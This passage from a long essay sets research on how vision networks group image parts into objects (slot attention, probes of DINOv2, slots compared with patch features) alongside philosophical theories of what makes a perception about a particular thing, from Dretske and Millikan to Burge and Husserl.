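After the first round, slot A has moved to 0.99 and slot B to −0.99, which makes the second division sharper. If both slots had started at the same value, each would have taken half of every region and they would have stayed identical. Starting them at random values prevents this. If the two starting values had been swapped, slot B would have ended up with the coin.

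None of these steps is defined in terms of objects. The network learns useful maps because it is trained to rebuild the image from the slots. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask showing where that picture should appear, then uses the masks to combine the pictures into one. On images of simple rendered solids, Locatello and colleagues report a score of 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 100 is perfect and random grouping scores about 0. A version that replaced the competition with an ordinary network scored 60.4.

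Real photographs have more complicated textures. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that one successor, DINOSAUR, reconstructs a pretrained network's features of the image rather than the image itself.

### Keeping a slot on the same thing

If the method makes a new random start with every frame of a video, the coin may be in slot A in one frame and slot B in the next. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes two extensions to video that make slots more consistent by predicting more than the image. SAVi predicts how each point moves between frames, and SAVi++ predicts depth.

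*Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) trains for consistency directly. Its method, SlotContrast, rewards a slot for resembling itself in the next frame and differing from all other slots. Within a single video, the network could satisfy this rule just by giving the slots very different starting values, so the comparison also includes slots from other videos. The slots for two identical coins must still differ, so they have to encode something besides appearance, such as position. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) also aims to separate a slot's record of appearance from its record of identity.

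Changes of viewpoint raise the same difficulty. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, use a method that represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs in space and adjusts the blobs until they reproduce photographs taken from many places. Their system divides each slot's 128 numbers into 122 for what the object is and 6 for what varies from scene to scene, such as its pose and scale. The 122 numbers have to come from a codebook of 11 entries shared by all scenes. The system trains each blob's identity to match the right entry in every photograph, so a cup keeps its label as the camera moves around it.

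On one set of tabletop scenes, the system scored 0.87 for grouping the objects' pixels, against 0.70 for the best earlier method in the comparison. But its masks overlapped the true objects less well, and each set of scenes contained only 11 different objects. The codebook also stores kinds of object, so two identical cups should match the same entry, just as two coins from one mint share all their geometrical invariants.

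*3D-DLP* (Zhang, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) uses "particles" in place of slots. Each particle has a position in three dimensions, a size, a transparency and a description of local appearance. The system starts from a grid of small coloured cubes and proposes particles by clustering cubes that are close together and similar in colour. Changing a particle's position and decoding the result produces a scene in which the object has moved. Zhang and colleagues report that a robot controller using these particles did better on 22 simulated tasks than controllers using two-dimensional particles or the undivided grid.

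### Grouping without slots

A vision transformer such as DINOv2 has no slots, only a vector for each patch of the image, which it updates from layer to layer as the patches exchange information. To find out whether these vectors already contain grouping, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal vectors without changing the network. Given the vectors x and y of two patches, it estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

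P(same) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b come from training on photographs in which people have marked the objects.

The formula multiplies the two vectors because belonging together is a relation between patches. Suppose one number in each vector is 1 for patches of the left coin and −1 for patches of the right coin. The product is 1 for two patches from the same coin and −1 for a mixed pair. No single threshold on the sum can separate these cases, because the sum is 2 or −2 for same-coin pairs and 0 for mixed pairs. Probes that only added the vectors did worse, as expected.

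With DINOv2, the probe classified 90.2 per cent of pairs correctly. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time, because most pairs come from different objects. The probe removed about 64 per cent of the errors left by that rule. Its accuracy was 84.2 per cent with a network trained to label images, 82.9 per cent with one trained to match images with captions, and only 76.3 per cent with one trained to fill in missing patches. The ability therefore depends on the training and does not come with the architecture.

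A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by shuffling the part of each vector that the probe relied on. A standard score for marking out individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINOv2 also did worse on its original training task. This is reasonable evidence that the network uses the information, although shuffling might also have damaged other information.

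In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) studied which cues networks use to group parts into objects. They showed networks two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up. The probe became less accurate but stayed well above chance. Continuous contours therefore help, but so do other cues such as nearness and similarity. They also found that some attention heads, which pass information between patches, respond strongly when a curve continues from one patch to the next. Disabling these heads often hurt grouping more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones.

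### Distance, parts and identical copies

An average accuracy can hide which pairs the probe gets wrong. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the signal changes with the distance, d, between two patches of one object. ("Horizon" here just means a range and has nothing to do with Husserl's term.) The probability of grouping them roughly follows

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

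On one large set of photographs, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with a length λ of about 5.5 patches and a floor c of about 0.43. In another set, the probe correctly grouped 97.5 per cent of pairs in objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6 per cent in objects covering 64 or more. A chain of neighbouring pairs could still connect the two ends of a long table, much as overlapping views connect the two faces of a coin, but the probe scores each pair separately.

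The floor seems to reflect what kind of thing a patch belongs to, because the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. Li and colleagues had seen something similar in a picture of several red cars, where the middle layers distinguished the cars but the later layers increasingly grouped them together.

Singal also found that the probe groups a handle with its mug as often as it groups two patches of the mug together. That grouping suits someone who wants to pick up the mug, but it is less useful for a theory like Biederman's, in which recognising the mug depends on treating the handle as a separate part. There may be no single correct grouping, since a handle is both an object in its own right and part of the mug.

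Singal found that partial hiding made almost no difference when comparing objects of similar size. But when Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that objects overlapped more, the share of binding information in DINOv2's pooled features fell from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent. These results are compatible because Singal asked whether two patches go together, while Huang and colleagues asked which colour goes with which shape.

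The amount of binding information also depends on where in the network one looks. Using images of 18 coloured shapes, Huang and colleagues found that DINOv2's single summary vector contained 48.5 per cent of this information, while the full set of patches contained 92.2 per cent.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) makes the test stricter by comparing only patches from objects of the same kind and matching the pairs for distance and direction, so neither category nor nearness can show which patches belong together. Similarity between DINOv2's patch vectors hardly distinguished one object from another. It ranked a pair of patches from the same object above a pair from two different objects 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The best attention head did so 80 per cent of the time.

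The explanation lies in which parts of the image a patch draws information from. In the selected heads, patches of one object tend to draw on a common region, even when they look as different as a head and a torso. The paper calls the average location of that region an address:

μ_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j

A_ij is the attention from patch i to patch j, and p_j is the position of patch j. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own address, which moved when the copy was moved. Editing part of a single patch's vector could also redirect its attention from one person to another. Later heads still favoured the original person, so the edit changed where one head got its information, not an identity shared across the whole network.

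### Slots against patches

If ordinary networks already group patches, slots need to offer more than grouping. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, connected either slots or plain patch features to pretrained language models and trained the combined systems to answer questions about photographs. The results below are for DINOv2 features and the Vicuna language model, using the best of three slot methods on each test.

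| Test | What it mainly asks | Patches | Best slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Is a named thing in the picture? | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| CV-Bench | How are things arranged? | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| GQA | Varied questions about a scene | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| RefCOCO | Where is the thing described? | 67.4 | 45.1 |

Slots did better in a few other combinations, but they generally did worse. The gap is widest when the system has to locate something.

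Dey and colleagues tested what the slots had lost by keeping each slot's mask and replacing its contents with the average of the original patch features inside that mask. With seven slots and the FT-DINO method, a simple classifier identified the object's category 61.2 per cent of the time from the averages and 49.1 per cent from the slots. Horizontal position was also easier to recover from the averages. Increasing the number of slots to 144 improved both but did not close the gap. But for DINOSAUR, slots and averages were almost equal, so the loss depends on how a method fills its slots.

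FT-DINO divides scenes more accurately than DINOSAUR, and when both used averaged patch features, FT-DINO's masks led to better answers. Grouping therefore helps, and much of the damage to the answers comes from how some methods process the features afterwards.

Patch features don't fully solve the problem either. When Dey and colleagues blacked out the parts of each image that were irrelevant to the question, one current system's score on POPE rose from 78.7 to 81.9. They traced much of the interference to the language model, whose answers were affected by the other objects even when it had good features for the relevant one.

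The best case for slots comes from tests with unfamiliar combinations of properties. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained systems on scenes containing only some combinations of properties such as shape, size and material, then asked about the withheld combinations. A system might have seen red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes. In one set of scenes, a small question-answering network answered 71.1 per cent of questions correctly with seven slots and 58.8 per cent with 256 patches. Systems using slots also needed fewer training images.

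The advantage of slots shrank with a larger question-answering network. When that network was also trained on most of the possible combinations, patches scored higher than slots, by 85.4 to 82.5 per cent in the same set of scenes. Slots seem to help most when data, variety or computing power is scarce, because they do some of the sorting in advance. This fits the results of Dey and colleagues, whose language models had already been trained on enormous amounts of text. Kapl and colleagues used only computer-generated scenes with three to six objects, which are much easier to divide into slots than a crowded photograph.

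Experiments on planning give some further support for slots. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that push a T-shaped block to a target by predicting the effects of their actions. Success rose as the slots separated the objects better, then levelled off. Systems with well-separated slots succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time, against 74.7 per cent for those whose slots broke objects up and mixed them with the background. When the slots were good, adding a signal about the position of the system's own body, a rough counterpart to kinaesthesis, raised success by only 0.6 percentage points. But even without this signal, the system already had information about its own movement, from the actions it was taking.

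The slot-based planner performed best when objects changed colour, but a planner that used DINOv2's patches was nearly as robust. Both did far better than a planner that learned its features from scratch, so Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to pretraining. Every planner failed when an object changed shape, because a new shape moves differently when pushed.

Overall, the comparisons support keeping detailed patch features and using grouping to select among them. Compressing each object into one vector is worthwhile mainly when the scene is simple or the system that reads the vectors is small.

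### From one image to several views

Grouping within an image identifies which parts belong to one object, a step that earlier accounts of unity took for granted. Poincaré's viewer could correct for the ball's movement only after picking the ball out from the wall. Ullman's test for rigid motion treated two coins glued to a tray as one object, but did not count a walking cat as one because its shape changes. Contours can separate the glued coins in a single picture, and a system that groups parts with wholes can keep the cat's legs with its body however they move.

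Linking the groups in one picture to those in the next is a separate task. Li and colleagues trained their probe on pairs of patches from the same image, and they suggest that the network uses position to tell similar things apart. This works well within one picture because two coins can't be in the same place. After the viewer walks to the window, though, the coin is somewhere else in her view, and a duplicate may be where the first coin was. The addresses of identical zebras have the same limitation, and *Objects as Addresses* leaves identity over time for future work.

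Grouping within one picture also can't connect the two faces of a coin. A system needs something else to link them, such as a remembered model of coins or a continuous series of views. SlotContrast relies on continuity, because its training rewards slots for staying similar from one frame to the next. If somebody swapped the coin for an exact duplicate between two frames, its slot should stay the same, and the system would mistake the duplicate for the original, just as a viewer who blinked during the swap would.

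## Whether a stable model is enough for aboutness

A slot that stays the same when somebody swaps the coin for a duplicate holds a stable description. So does a three-dimensional model that gives a coin the same shape from every side. Even if a system had the best possible description of this kind (flat, round, silver, 2.4 centimetres across, with a head on one face), we could still ask what makes that description about the coin on the table.

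If two coins from the same mint are in different rooms and the system faces one of them, its description fits both equally well, so fit can't be what makes the description about that coin rather than the other. If an oval seen face-on triggers the system's model of a round coin, we would call that a mistake. But if the model is about whatever triggers it, then it is about both round coins and ovals seen face-on, and the system has made no mistake.

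Adding the coin's position seems to help with the identical coins, since only one coin can be half a metre in front of the system. But a duplicate system in a duplicate room would have the same description, including the words "in front of me". Husserl thought of such a case in 1911. *On Husserl's Twin Earth* (Hirvonen, 2023) quotes a manuscript in which two people on two celestial bodies make the same statements about surroundings that appear exactly alike. Husserl asked whether "this" doesn't mean something different for each of them. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam made a similar thought experiment famous, with two planets that differ only in the chemistry of what people there call water. He concluded that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings, a view called externalism.

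### Information and learning

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain aboutness in terms of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal carries the information that a thing is round only if the probability that the thing is round, given the signal, is 1. If 95 of every 100 things that trigger the model are round and the other five are oval, the probability is 0.95, so the model doesn't carry the information that anything is round. Unlike a perception, information in this sense can't be false.

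Dretske's remedy was to appeal to learning. A child learns to recognise coins in conditions where only coins trigger the relevant internal state. The state acquires its content during the lessons and keeps it, so it is false when an oval triggers it later. Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that an oval would have triggered the state during the lessons too, if a teacher had shown her one. The state therefore indicated "a coin or a face-on oval" all along, and the later response is no mistake.

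In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets steer the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface that would harm them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into the oxygen. The bacteria are then in error if their magnets are supposed to indicate oxygen-free water, but working perfectly if the magnets are supposed to indicate the local magnetic field. The same uncertainty affects vision. In *Retinal images and object files*, Weksler imagines a neuron that fires whenever there is an ellipse on the retina. In normal conditions it also fires whenever something outside the eye casts an ellipse, so the correlation leaves open which of the two it represents.

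Dretske thought that an animal could avoid this uncertainty if it could reach the same internal state by many routes. A coin can trigger the model by casting a circle or a narrow ellipse, or by its feel in the hand, and all these routes have the coin in common. We could still say that the model indicates a long list of patterns. Dretske replied that an animal capable of learning can always add new signs to the list, so no fixed list stays correlated with the state over time. This is a good reason to think the model is about the coin and not the patterns, and it applies only to states that are stable across patterns. It is a weaker reason to think the model is about the coin and not an oval, since ovals can cast all the same outlines. For example, an oval twice as high as it is wide looks circular when its long axis tilts 60 degrees away from the viewer.

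Dretske's account handles the identical coins more easily. *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) distinguishes the properties a state represents from the thing it represents as having them. A pressure gauge can give the same reading on two tyres, and the reading is about whichever tyre the gauge is connected to. Similarly, the system's description is about the coin that reflects light into its sensors. But the lamp is also connected to the sensors, so a connection alone isn't enough. Perhaps the description limits the candidates to solid bodies in a certain direction, and the connection determines which one the description is about.

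### What the model is for

Ruth Millikan, in "Biosemantics" (1989), explained what a representation is about by looking at the systems that use it rather than at what triggers it. On her theory, a representation is about the condition that must hold for those systems to perform their function in the way that has historically worked. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Learning can also create functions. If a child has learned to use her model of a coin to grip round things, the model is wrong when it makes her shape her grip for a disc and the thing is an oval.

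Tyler Burge, one of the two critics of the coin-search experiments, thinks that usefulness and accuracy are different standards. A review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his argument. An animal that detects predators too readily often misrepresents its surroundings, but fleeing from false alarms might make it stronger and more agile, and so more likely to survive. Millikan could reply that fleeing was useful to the animal's ancestors mainly because it got them away from predators, and that the exercise was a side effect.

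Small inaccuracies are harder for Millikan to explain. An oval 97 per cent as wide as it is high is as easy to pick up as a coin, so a model that represents it as perfectly round is slightly inaccurate even though every action it guides succeeds. Millikan could say that the model represents the oval only as "near enough round". But then a psychologist who measured the 3 per cent discrepancy would not be measuring an error, although psychologists ordinarily describe such results as errors.

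Function can single out an individual only where it matters which individual it is. If two coins are identical, the child can grip either one and buy the same cup of coffee with it. But a reed warbler gains nothing by feeding a cuckoo chick, no matter how well the chick fits the warbler's model of its own young, so Millikan can count this case of mistaken identity as an error.

### Matching structure

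Robert Cummins and Nicholas Shea give structure a larger role. A map represents a town partly because distances on the map correspond to distances in the town, and a model of a coin might represent it in a similar way. Husserl objected to any theory based on resemblance alone. In his example, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the matches in a matchbox resemble one another, but none is a picture of another. Shared structure has the same weakness, since the correspondence between model and coin holds equally in both directions. Such correspondences are also easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if we can choose any relations we like, any collection with enough members can have any given structure.

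Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), distinguished a representation's content from its target, the thing the system is using it to represent on that occasion. A chess program reserves part of its memory for the current position. If the arrangement stored there differs from the board, the program is in error, even though that arrangement perfectly represents some other position. Similarly, the model of a coin always represents a round disc, but its target is whatever the system is looking at, so the two don't match when the target is an oval. The distinction explains error well but doesn't help with the identical coins, because the content fits both. Cummins explained targets by the function of the part of the system that uses the representation, so he still needs to explain how that function selects one coin.

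Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) excludes trivial matches by requiring that the system's own processing use the relations that correspond. The correspondence must also help explain how the system succeeds at something that evolution or learning has made it good at. One of his main examples is the rat's hippocampus, where some cells fire when the rat is in particular places. While the rat rests, cells for neighbouring places can fire one after another. If the rat uses these sequences to choose a short route, the order of the cells corresponds to the layout of the maze and helps explain the choice. The same layout could exist in another building, but the cells acquired their links to places while the rat explored this maze.

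Husserl dealt with the problem of resemblance differently. He held that nothing is a picture of something else until somebody takes it as one, and he used this against the idea that we see things by means of inner pictures. We would first have to perceive the inner picture, which would require another picture, and so on without end. Shea's rats avoid this regress because they use the sequences without having to perceive them.

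### Burge on perception and registration

Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, argues that the first stages of vision are not yet perception. States at these stages are caused by features of the surroundings, correlate with them, and even have the function of doing so. Burge calls this registration, and he holds that nothing in the nature of such states makes them accurate or inaccurate. If he is right, a state can correlate with something, and have the biological function of doing so, without being about it.

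Perception differs from merely reacting to a stimulus, according to Burge, because it involves constancies, which he defines as capacities to represent something as the same. Biologists can explain how an amoeba reacts to light without calling the reaction correct or incorrect. To explain shape constancy, psychologists have to describe how vision derives a distant thing's shape from an ambiguous outline, and why it sometimes gets the shape wrong. The perceiver doesn't have to know the principles behind this process. Burge says the visual system no more represents them than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. He is sure that constancies are sufficient for perception, and conjectures that they are also necessary.

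A stable response to changing conditions isn't enough for aboutness. In bright light the pupil narrows, which keeps the amount of light reaching the retina steadier, but the pupil doesn't perceive anything. Burge's definition of constancy excludes this reflex, because a constancy requires representing something as the same. The definition therefore presupposes the notion of representation. Burge can accept that, since he isn't trying to explain representation in terms of something simpler. His test for representation is whether a good explanation of the system has to mention accuracy. Constancy is therefore useful evidence that a system perceives things, but it doesn't explain what makes a state represent something.

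Burge's account does deal with both the oval and the identical coins. He thinks perceptions are structured like the phrase "that round thing". One part of the perception, corresponding to "that", picks out a particular thing, and causation determines which one. When an oval triggers the model, "that" picks out the oval and "round" is false of it. When one of two identical coins is in view, "that" picks out the coin causing the perception.

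The philosopher P. F. Strawson had set a much higher standard. According to the review, he thought that referring to a particular thing required general criteria for distinguishing things and recognising them again. Burge objects that a perceiver can single out a thing just by perceiving it, without having any general criteria in mind. If such criteria were required, he argues, many animals and young children could not perceive particular things.

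### Keeping hold of one thing

Experiments on multiple-object tracking show that adults can follow particular things without relying on how they look. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced the method in 1988. They showed people up to ten identical crosses on a screen and flashed some of them to mark them as targets. All the crosses then moved unpredictably, and people had to respond to events at the targets but not at the others. With five targets among ten crosses, people were right more than 85 per cent of the time.

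In a common later version, viewers pick out all the targets at the end. If someone has kept track of k out of five targets and guesses the others from the remaining 10 − k items, the share she can expect to get right is

[k + (5 − k)² ÷ (10 − k)] ÷ 5

| Targets tracked (k) | Expected share correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 100% |

A score of 85 per cent in this version would therefore mean that she had tracked slightly more than four targets on average.

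Viewers might keep track of identical things by remembering a list of their positions and updating them one at a time. Pylyshyn and Storm simulated this process and found it would be right only about 40 per cent of the time. Pylyshyn concluded that vision has a small number of indexes that stay attached to things and work rather like the word "this". Other researchers think people divide their attention among several places at once. On either explanation, a viewer can follow one of several identical things without a description that fits it alone.

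Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs (1992) studied how vision connects a thing's past features to its present ones. In one form of their task, letters appeared briefly inside two frames. The empty frames then moved to new places, a letter appeared in one of them, and the viewer had to name it. Weksler explains that people named a letter faster if they had seen it earlier in the same frame than if they had seen it in the other one. The advantage is usually no more than a few tens of milliseconds, but familiarity with the letter can't explain it, because the viewer had seen both letters.

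Kahneman and colleagues proposed that vision opens an "object file" for each thing and updates the file as the thing moves or changes. In their example, onlookers take something in the sky for a bird, then a plane, and finally Superman, but the "it" stays the same throughout. This "it" plays much the same role as Husserl's determinable X.

In tracking experiments that Pylyshyn published in 2004, each target started with its own label, such as a number. People could still pick out the targets at the end, but they were much worse at saying which label each one had started with. They seem to have confused targets with one another more often than with the other items.

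Nothing travels across the screen in these experiments either. Different pixels light up in turn, and vision treats the series of patches as one moving thing. This rule can also mislead people about solid things. If an experimenter swaps a hidden coin for its duplicate, the viewer may keep using the file opened for the first coin, though its information now comes from the second. On Burge's account, a present perception of "that coin" is about the duplicate. It is less clear what "the coin I have been watching" refers to.

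### Aboutness from conscious experience

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson in a 2002 paper, think that these theories leave out the most important thing, what an experience is like for the person having it. When a coin looks round and tilted, the experience is accurate only if something round and tilted is there. If the thing is oval, the experience is inaccurate, whatever triggers it and however the person's visual system evolved.

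One argument for the view uses an imagined creature that forms by chance and is exactly like a living person, with the same experiences. Millikan accepts that its states would at first be about nothing, because they would have no history to give them a function. People who find this unbelievable have a reason to look for aboutness in the experience itself. But the argument has limited force, because we cannot independently check our judgements about such a creature.

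Conscious experience doesn't distinguish the identical coins, because looking at either could be the same for the viewer. Brian Loar imagined a person who can't tell real lemons from hallucinated ones. He held that all her experiences purport to present a particular thing, even when there is no lemon. Horgan and Tienson likewise accept that referring to a particular thing depends partly on connections with the world. To refer to the coin without any such connection, the experience would need what critics, according to Moran, disparage as a "noetic ray".

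Phenomenal intentionality therefore offers an answer to Kant's question about what makes ideas even seem to point beyond themselves. On this view, causation then determines which coin the experience is about. The view also fits experiences whose object doesn't exist, the cases that led Brentano to call thinking only "quasi-relational".

Unconscious vision is a problem for this view. Henke and Weksler suggested that an elliptical outline may guide a person's search without her experiencing it. Defenders could say that her visual system merely registers the ellipse, in Burge's sense. That seems reasonable for an outline, but psychologists also describe unconscious estimates of depth and shape as accurate or inaccurate. Besides, an afterimage is conscious but doesn't seem to be a thing in the room. Something about how experiences are organised must make the coin seem independent of the viewer.

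### What further experience would confirm

According to Husserl's *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), an object of any kind points to a rule for other possible experiences of it as the same thing. Some of these experiences verify what a person took the object to be. Others nullify it, and what she meant then has the character of being "cancelled". This happens when, for example, she takes a coin to be round, then walks around it and sees that it is oval.

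Husserl holds that only further experience can reveal such an error. In a passage that the Stanford article quotes, he says that even what seems beyond doubt can turn out to be deceptive, but only because of other evidence of the same kind. He can therefore explain error without requiring anyone to compare experience with a thing outside all experience.

One person's experiences might fit together and still be private. In the book's *Fifth Meditation*, Husserl considers the objection that his method leaves the philosopher alone with her mind. He replies that she experiences the world as "actually there for everyone", and other people as subjects who perceive that same world and her in it. An earlier version of the Stanford article explains how this supports objectivity. To put herself in the place of a friend across the table, the viewer has to assume that her friend's surroundings are largely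 the same as her own. She thereby treats the coin as independent of her viewpoint.

Husserl went further and held that something can't be objective if it is in principle inaccessible to other people. This is another reason an afterimage doesn't seem to be a thing in the room, since nobody else can look at it.

Other people can also reveal that there are two coins. In his 1907 lectures, Husserl imagined someone who sees the front of one thing and then the back of another just like it, and takes them for two sides of one thing. He said the two perceptions are similar in sense but not identical in sense. A friend who saw both things could correct her. But even before that, something must make her first look about this coin and not its duplicate. The rule for checking a coin has the same content for both coins, so the difference must lie in where the checking starts. The earlier Stanford article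 makes a similar suggestion when it compares the determinable X to a mental file that leads back to the first encounter with a thing, though it notes that the situation is more complicated if someone replaces the thing unnoticed.

Interpreters disagree about whether Husserl thought that the thing itself helps to determine what a person means. Føllesdal and others think he didn't. On their reading, two perceptions have the same meaning if the person takes their objects to be the same. The 1911 manuscript supports them, because Husserl denies there that sameness of meaning depends on whether the perceptions really belong to the same object. Hirvonen answers that Husserl was discussing only "own-meaning", or how things count for the person, which he distinguished from a meaning's "valid relation" to its object. The 1907 passage favours Hirvonen, because in it the sense differs even though the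 person notices no difference. The 1911 manuscript is less clear, and Hirvonen calls his reading of it tentative.

A lasting illusion is a harder test for Husserl. Some illusions last a lifetime but can be exposed by measurement. The moon looks larger near the horizon, for example, but photographs show that its image is no larger there. Suppose, though, that someone swapped two identical coins in an empty room a century ago and left no trace. Everything people later experience fits the belief that the coins never moved. Husserl could say that a witness would have seen the swap. But the obvious reason a witness would have seen it is that it happened. The fact then seems to explain the possible confirmation, whereas an account that defines reality by possible confirmation needs the possible confirmation to explain the fact.

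This is why critics call Husserl an idealist. According to the current Stanford article, he held that the only meaningful reality is the one people would agree on at the end of inquiry. A. D. Smith reads him as claiming that nothing would exist without consciousness. Hirvonen disagrees and reads Husserl as claiming that consciousness only makes it possible for an existing world to appear. Hirvonen cites Husserl's 1930 statement that the existence of the real world is "quite indubitable" and a 1934 letter in which Husserl says that no ordinary realist is as realistic as he is.

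These remarks are weak evidence for realism, since an idealist can be just as certain that coins exist. The dispute is about what their existence depends on, and the Stanford article quotes Husserl's claim that the world's being-in-itself can't mean independence from "an actually existing consciousness". This counts against Hirvonen's reading, although Husserl also insisted that a material thing is not an experience.

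Hirvonen also argues that externalism leads to realism, because if differences that a person can't detect help determine what she means, there must be a real world beyond her reach. The identical coins don't establish this. The viewer can't tell them apart from where she stands, but someone who put them side by side would count two, and a traveller could fly from one of Husserl's celestial bodies to the other. An idealist like Husserl, as Smith reads him, can accept that what a person means depends on more than she can currently detect. To refute him, Hirvonen would need a difference that no possible experience could reveal. Even the swap a century ago isn't an example, since someone could have been in the room to see it.
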